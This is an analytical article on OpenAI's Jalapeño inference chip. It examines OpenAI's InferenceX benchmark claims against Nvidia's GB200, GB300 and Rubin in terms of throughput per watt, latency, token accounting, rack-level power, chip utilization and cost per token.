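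OpenAI is also investing in the design process. It is advertising for a *Software Engineer, Silicon Design Methodology* to build tools that let "a small silicon team" develop complex chips. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reported in October that the two companies are building a specialized AI model to operate chip-design software. Many of OpenAI's competitors use Synopsys's tools, and they could shorten their schedules too if the partners sell the model widely.

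Futurum Group proposes watching whether the second chip takes less time than the first. If it takes longer, that would be evidence that the nine months were exceptional, especially because OpenAI's models have improved so much since 2025. A shorter time would be harder to interpret, because the team can also reuse Jalapeño's tested circuits.

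## Measured speed and performance per watt

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark of complete inference requests. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a test that runs continuously across hundreds of chips and the popular serving frameworks. The test measures how fast each user receives tokens and how many tokens the whole system processes. Repeating the run with more users each time gives a curve of these two measurements, from fast service under light load to slow service with full batches. OpenAI compared Jalapeño's curve with the best results that other accelerators had reached by July 2026.

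Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The A0 chips produced one token per pass, without speculative decoding. OpenAI divided each system's throughput by the rated power of its accelerator packages: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for the newer GB300. These ratings leave out host processors, switches and cooling.

In *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, Constantin (2026) objected that OpenAI had run the tests itself, and against a part that Nvidia had already superseded. Shan and colleagues did not run the full set of benchmarks, but they watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory, so invented results are unlikely. OpenAI still supplied all the numbers and chose which models and settings to show. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because OpenAI doesn't sell the chip.

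| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens per second per kW, Jalapeño | 85,448 | 19,641 | 18,195 |
| Peak tokens per second per kW, rival | 44,960 | 11,781 | 11,862 |
| Jalapeño's advantage | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| Shortest complete request, Jalapeño | 1.03 s | 1.65 s | 1.56 s |
| Shortest complete request, rival | 1.80 s | 5.99 s | 5.31 s |
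| Jalapeño's advantage | 1.7× | 3.6× | 3.4× |
| Shortest time between tokens, Jalapeño | 0.69 ms | 1.43 ms | 1.44 ms |
| Shortest time between tokens, rival | 1.87 ms | 5.90 ms | 5.48 ms |
| Jalapeño's advantage | 2.7× | 4.1× | 3.8× |

The peak rates come from large batches and the shortest times come from lightly loaded systems, so no single setting produces all three advantages. At the shortest times, an agent that makes 50 such requests to DeepSeek R1 in a row would wait a total of 83 seconds on Jalapeño and five minutes on GB300.

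OpenAI says that Jalapeño's lead was even larger on OpenAI's own frontier models, and suggests that the design becomes more valuable as workloads get larger. It published no figures for those models. In the public results, however, Jalapeño's advantages over GB300 are all slightly smaller on Kimi K2.5, the larger model, than on DeepSeek R1.

### What counts as a token

OpenAI reports throughput in "mixed" tokens without defining the term, but the figures only make sense if they count prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. At its fastest setting on DeepSeek R1, GB300 gave each user 169 tokens per second and processed 118 mixed tokens per second per kilowatt. If it was serving one user, as Shan and colleagues report for the equivalent GB200 result, and only answer tokens counted, the system's rated power would have been 169/118 = 1.4 kilowatts, which is the power of a single GB300 package.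 But the model's weights take up about 356 gigabytes in 4-bit form, more than the 309 gigabytes one package can hold.

Including the prompt, the system processed about 9,200 tokens in 5.99 seconds, or 1,540 per second. That implies about nine packages, or eight, a common size for such a group, if the average request was a tenth shorter than its nominal length.

Roughly eight of every nine tokens in the headline figures are prompt tokens. About 2,200 of Jalapeño's 19,641 mixed tokens on DeepSeek R1 are answer tokens.

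### Where the ratios of 54 to 104 come from

OpenAI also reports much larger advantages at the fastest speed each rival could reach, where Jalapeño processed 54 times as many tokens per kilowatt on GPT-OSS 120B, 104 times as many on DeepSeek R1 and 56 times as many on Kimi K2.5.

GB300 needs eight or nine packages working for a single DeepSeek R1 user to deliver 169 tokens per second. Jalapeño can run much faster than that, so at 169 tokens per second it can still serve a batch of users. At that speed it processed 12,258 mixed tokens per second per kilowatt, or about 950 answer tokens per second per chip, enough for five or six users on each chip. That is 52 times GB300's output per package. Because Jalapeño's package has half the rated power, its output per rated watt is 104 times GB300's.

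The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio mostly reflects how inefficient GB300 becomes at the top of its speed range, where its 118 tokens per kilowatt are a hundredth of its peak. At a slightly higher speed, GB300 could not serve the model and the ratio would be infinite.

Nvidia's comparisons have the same problem. In one result, Rubin produced 5.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) attributes the size of that gap to GB300 running at its last, barely viable setting.

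According to Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño's advantage over the next best chip for Kimi K2.5 is 1.5 times at peak throughput, more than 9 times at 100 tokens per second per user, and 56 times at 182 tokens per second per user. Operators should compare the chips at the speed they want to offer. However, an operator who wanted to offer 182 tokens per second on GB300 would use speculative decoding, which extends that system's range.

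### The harder comparison on DeepSeek R1

At Hot Chips, OpenAI also compared Jalapeño, still producing one token per pass, with a GB300 that used multi-token prediction. Jalapeño's advantage fell to about 1.5 times the peak tokens per kilowatt and 2.2 times lower latency for a complete request.

ServeTheHome writes that the Nvidia baselines in OpenAI's talk use multi-token prediction, but OpenAI's charts label the three main comparisons as single-token. OpenAI's labels are probably right, because a separate comparison with multi-token prediction would have been pointless if the other baselines already used it, and its results clearly differ from those of the main three.

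Across the two comparisons, speculative decoding raises GB300's peak by only about 11 percent, from 11,781 to roughly 13,000 tokens per second per kilowatt, but cuts its shortest request from 5.99 seconds to about 3.6. The smaller gain at peak is expected, since speculative decoding helps least in full batches. The agent with 50 requests would now wait three minutes on GB300, still more than twice as long as on Jalapeño.

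OpenAI expects multi-token prediction to make Jalapeño three to five times faster at the same efficiency. It made complete requests on GB300 only about 1.65 times faster, so OpenAI would need a better draft model, a faster checking step, or both. Multi-token prediction also speeds up only decoding. At 1.43 milliseconds per token, decoding an answer of 920 to 1,024 tokens takes 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, which leaves 0.2 to 0.3 seconds of the request for prefill and other delays. If decoding became three to five times faster and nothing else changed, the whole request would be about 2 to 3.5 times faster.

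### Per chip and per rack

OpenAI considers performance per unit of power more useful than performance per chip. Multiplying its peak figures by the package ratings gives the output of each package:

| Peak tokens per second per package | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jalapeño | 59,800 | 13,700 | 12,700 |
| Rival | 54,000 (GB200) | 16,500 (GB300) | 16,600 (GB300) |

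A GB300 package processes 20 percent more DeepSeek tokens and 30 percent more Kimi tokens than a Jalapeño package, but it contains two compute dies and has twice the rated power. The difference per package doesn't contradict OpenAI's efficiency claim, but it affects cost and the number of chips OpenAI has to buy.

Dividing throughput by package power favors Jalapeño, because its packages account for a smaller share of total system power. The accelerator and host racks together draw 1.26 kilowatts per chip. Based on that figure, Jalapeño's peak is about 10,900 tokens per second per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 and 10,100 on Kimi K2.5.

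The equivalent power figure for a GB300 rack is uncertain. Shan and colleagues loosely compare the power draw of the two Jalapeño racks, about 160 kilowatts, with that of a "double-wide" GB300 rack, which suggests a similar figure for one rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) reported an operating power of 60 kilowatts for 48 GB300 GPUs in a November benchmark, which scales to 90 kilowatts for 72. But that is only 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, less than the rating of the package alone, and the system was handling just one request per GPU. It can't represent a fully loaded rack. The table includes both figures and an assumed value between them:

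| GB300 rack power | GB300 tokens per second per kW, DeepSeek R1 | Jalapeño's advantage, DeepSeek R1 | Jalapeño's advantage, Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 kW | 13,200 | 0.8× | 0.8× |
| 135 kW | 8,800 | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 160 kW | 7,400 | 1.5× | 1.4× |

A GB300 rack would match Jalapeño's performance per watt if it drew 109 kilowatts on DeepSeek R1 or 118 on Kimi K2.5. Its 72 GB300 packages are rated at 101 kilowatts, which would leave only 8 or 17 kilowatts for the rest of the rack, including host processors and switches. Jalapeño therefore probably keeps a lead at rack level, but a smaller one than in OpenAI's package-level figures. The lead is safer on GPT-OSS 120B, because a GB200 rack would have to draw less than 82 kilowatts to match Jalapeño, and its packages alone are rated at 86.

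These calculations assume that a full rack works as efficiently as the smaller groups of chips tested. They also use the production figure for Jalapeño, although OpenAI sets aside more power than that for the host racks.

OpenAI says Jalapeño's sustained draw in these tests was at most 550 watts, or 79 percent of its rated power. At that draw, the chip processed at least 25,000 DeepSeek tokens per second per kilowatt. This is 2.1 times GB300's figure, but the comparison is unfair because it uses measured power for Jalapeño and rated power for GB300. If GB300 also drew 79 percent of its rated power, Jalapeño's advantage would return to 1.7 times. OpenAI has not published measurements of both systems under the same load.

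If the lower power draw holds for real traffic, OpenAI can install more chips on the same electrical supply than the 700-watt rating allows. It would need a way to limit power when many chips become busy at once.

### How close the chip comes to its limits

OpenAI claimed in June that Jalapeño runs close to its theoretical peak. The company did not publish utilization figures, but the August results allow a rough test of the claim.

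DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, which requires 74 billion operations. At peak throughput, Jalapeño therefore performs

13,700 × 74 billion ≈ 1.0 quadrillion operations per second

This is about 8 percent of Jalapeño's 4-bit peak of 13.4 quadrillion. GB300 performs 1.2 quadrillion out of 15, also about 8 percent. On Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, Jalapeño reaches 6 percent of its peak and GB300 reaches 7 percent. On GPT-OSS 120B, which uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, Jalapeño reaches just under 5 percent.

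These percentages leave out the arithmetic inside attention. Including it would raise Jalapeño's figure for DeepSeek R1 to about 11 percent, by a rough estimate. The percentages also use B0's published peak, but the tests used A0 chips, whose peak may have been about 5 percent lower. The largest uncertainty is the number format. If the activations had 8 bits, the chip could not use its full 4-bit rate. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño would then reach 30 percent of the 8-bit peak that Tom's Hardware gives, 3.4 quadrillion operations per second, and GB300 would reach 24 percent of its own 8-bit peak.

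Jalapeño doesn't come close to its arithmetic peak in any of these versions, and with the 4-bit rates it uses no larger a share of its peak than GB300 does. Its arithmetic peak per watt is 1.8 times GB300's, which could by itself account for its 1.7-fold advantage per watt at peak throughput.

Memory bandwidth is a better test for decode than arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also considers memory and communication between chips. If DeepSeek R1's weights are all in MXFP4, each token for a single user requires reading about 20 gigabytes. At 700 tokens per second, Jalapeño would then read 13.8 terabytes per second, which is 11 percent of the combined bandwidth of eight chips, assuming eight shared the model. GB300, also assuming eight chips, used about 5 percent at its fastest setting.

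OpenAI didn't state how many chips produced Jalapeño's fastest result. Shan and colleagues saw configurations with eight chips and with 32. If the result used 32, the share would be only 3 percent, and Jalapeño would have reached its speed partly by using more hardware. The comparison of shortest times doesn't hold power constant, unlike the comparison of tokens per kilowatt.

Jalapeño does best at a speed between these extremes. At 169 tokens per second per user, eight chips would serve about 45 DeepSeek users together. If the router chooses experts at random, each pass reads 76 percent of them. Every chip then reads about 34 gigabytes of weights and 2 gigabytes of KV cache per pass, and there are 169 passes per second:

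36 gigabytes × 169 ≈ 6.1 terabytes per second

That is 40 percent of Jalapeño's bandwidth. With a larger group of 32 chips serving 180 users, it would be 14 percent, because each weight read would serve more users. GB300 uses 5 percent of its bandwidth at the same speed.

The June claim therefore holds up fairly well as a comparison with GB300 at fast response speeds, but it does not describe the August results in general, where neither arithmetic nor bandwidth came close to the limit. In June, OpenAI's Richard Ho limited a similar claim to the company's "most important workloads", which run on OpenAI's own models. No public measurements exist for those models.

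### Rubin as the rival

Constantin's second objection is harder to answer, since Shan and colleagues agree that a comparison with Blackwell is "somewhat incomplete and unfair" and would expect a new custom chip to beat Blackwell.

The cloud company CoreWeave published the first Rubin measurements in July 2026. On DeepSeek R1, Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 at the same response speed. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the GB200 baseline used software from 2025. They compared the Rubin results with up-to-date GB300 results and found that Rubin's advantage was about twofold at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, rising to about fourfold at 200. The prompts and answers had the same lengths as in OpenAI's tests. CoreWeave used an engineering sample, and SemiAnalysis had not verified its results.

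Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño produces more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in July, even though Rubin used multi-token prediction. A rough calculation supports this claim for fast responses. At 350 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced 70,703 output tokens per second per megawatt. Jalapeño's fastest DeepSeek request produced about 1,000 tokens in 1.65 seconds. If that request ran on eight chips, and only their share of the rack power is counted, Jalapeño produced about 60,000 tokens per second per megawatt at twice Rubin's speed. If it ran on 32 chips, the figure would be only 15,000. Rubin's figure also includes the power for cooling the building, and Jalapeño's would be somewhat lower if it did too.

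For large, slow batches, Rubin probably does more work per megawatt than Jalapeño did in August, even if Jalapeño does more at interactive speeds. Jalapeño's peak advantage over a GB300 with multi-token prediction is a factor of 1.5 by package rating and about 1.1 by rack power, if a GB300 rack draws 135 kilowatts. Rubin's advantage over GB300 at slow speeds is a factor of about 2. One ratio counts output tokens and the other mixed tokens, but this doesn't matter because the prompt and answer lengths are the same.

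Nvidia has since published more Rubin results. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that Rubin achieved up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX. Nvidia called these preview results in its technical post on the test.

In November came results on MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The test used Kimi K3, a newer model than the Kimi K2.5 that OpenAI tested, and required at least 50 tokens per second per user:

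| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |

Rubin's advantage here is a factor of 11. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin results. GB300 was again running near the fast end of its range, with one request per accelerator. NVIDIA reports advantages of 5 to 10 times across the three models it tested.

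Rubin's advantage over GB300 ranges from a factor of 2 to 30, depending on the workload and the speed. Combining one of these ratios with OpenAI's 1.5 or 1.7 would not give a valid estimate of how Jalapeño compares with Rubin on agents. Both chips would have to run the same test. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, November 2026) states that InferenceX covers both, and it reports AgentX results for Google's TPUv7 on four models. As of early December 2026, no AgentX or MLPerf Endpoints result for Jalapeño had been found.

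### Short prompts, older models and unfinished software

Real agent traffic looks very different from the August test. AgentX replays recorded sessions of a coding agent. In its runs of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* lists KV cache handling, tokenization and scheduling as sources of overhead that a single-turn test does not reveal.

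A chip that handles short prompts well may not do so with long conversations. Quilici and colleagues report that AMD's MI355X could run Kimi K3 on short single-turn requests from the day the model was released, but that the public software was unusable on that chip for long multi-turn conversations during the first week.

OpenAI's test is still a reasonable way to judge the hardware. As Quilici and colleagues point out, fixed-length tests mostly measure the chip and its kernels, without the effects of routers and cache management. Long conversations might even suit Jalapeño, given its large memory and high bandwidth per watt. In DeepSeek R1's compressed format, the cache for 88,000 tokens takes 3.1 gigabytes per user, ten times as much as in the August test. It is unknown whether OpenAI's software can use the memory well on this kind of traffic.

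The age of the models is a weaker objection. Nvidia and AMD have published results on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Shan and colleagues note that larger and newer models are harder to get running on a new chip. But Jalapeño has enough memory for them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.49 terabytes in MXFP4, and a tray of eight Jalapeño chips has 1.86 terabytes. OpenAI would mainly have to write the kernels. Its engineers have also shown Jalapeño running GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark at 1.2 milliseconds per token, but without the throughput or power figures needed for a comparison.

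Unfinished software affects all three systems differently. Jalapeño's throughput was still rising quickly in August, and B0 should improve it further. Rubin was quick to start up because it can run kernels written for Blackwell, but Ibarra and colleagues expect engineers to rewrite those kernels to get its full speed. Shan and colleagues therefore compare Jalapeño with results from when the other two systems were new, using early results for Rubin and 2025 results for GB200. That is a fair way to judge progress, but a buyer has to compare the systems available on the same date.

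GB300's software is more mature, but its InferenceX results may understate what a skilled operator could achieve. Quilici and colleagues say the benchmark mainly follows public recipes to measure what ordinary customers get. OpenAI's team tuned its kernels for the three models in the test, which may account for some of Jalapeño's lead. OpenAI also writes its own software for the Nvidia chips it uses, so it could gain less from replacing them than the public comparison suggests, though only OpenAI has the data to measure this.

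### Cost per token

Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running an accelerator, including its share of the data center and electricity, costs an operator $1.84 per hour for GB200, $2.36 for GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. At its peak on DeepSeek R1, a GB300 processes about 59 million mixed tokens per hour, so a million tokens cost about 4 cents.

With large batches, a Jalapeño chip processes fewer tokens than a GB300, so it has to cost less per hour to match GB300's cost per token. The break-even price is $1.97 per hour on DeepSeek R1 and $1.81 on Kimi K2.5. If GB300 uses multi-token prediction and Jalapeño doesn't, the DeepSeek R1 figure falls to about $1.77. At higher response speeds, GB300's output drops sharply, so Jalapeño could cost much more per hour and still produce cheaper tokens.

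TechSpot reports that Broadcom's Hock Tan has promised a cost improvement of roughly 50 percent over standard AI GPUs, and it mentions both cost per kilowatt and cost per token as possible measures. If Tan meant half of GB300's cost per token at peak throughput, a Jalapeño chip running DeepSeek R1 would have to cost about 98 cents per hour. OpenAI and Broadcom have not published a price to check this against.

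Shan and colleagues estimate that Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. They attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's profit margins, which are high but lower than Nvidia's. Only Rubin's results in this comparison include speculative decoding. Shan and colleagues say the technique usually reduces costs by a factor of three to five, which would give Jalapeño a large lead. However, GB300 gained 11 percent from speculative decoding at peak throughput, which suggests that the saving would be much smaller for bulk work. A factor of three to five is more plausible for fast responses.
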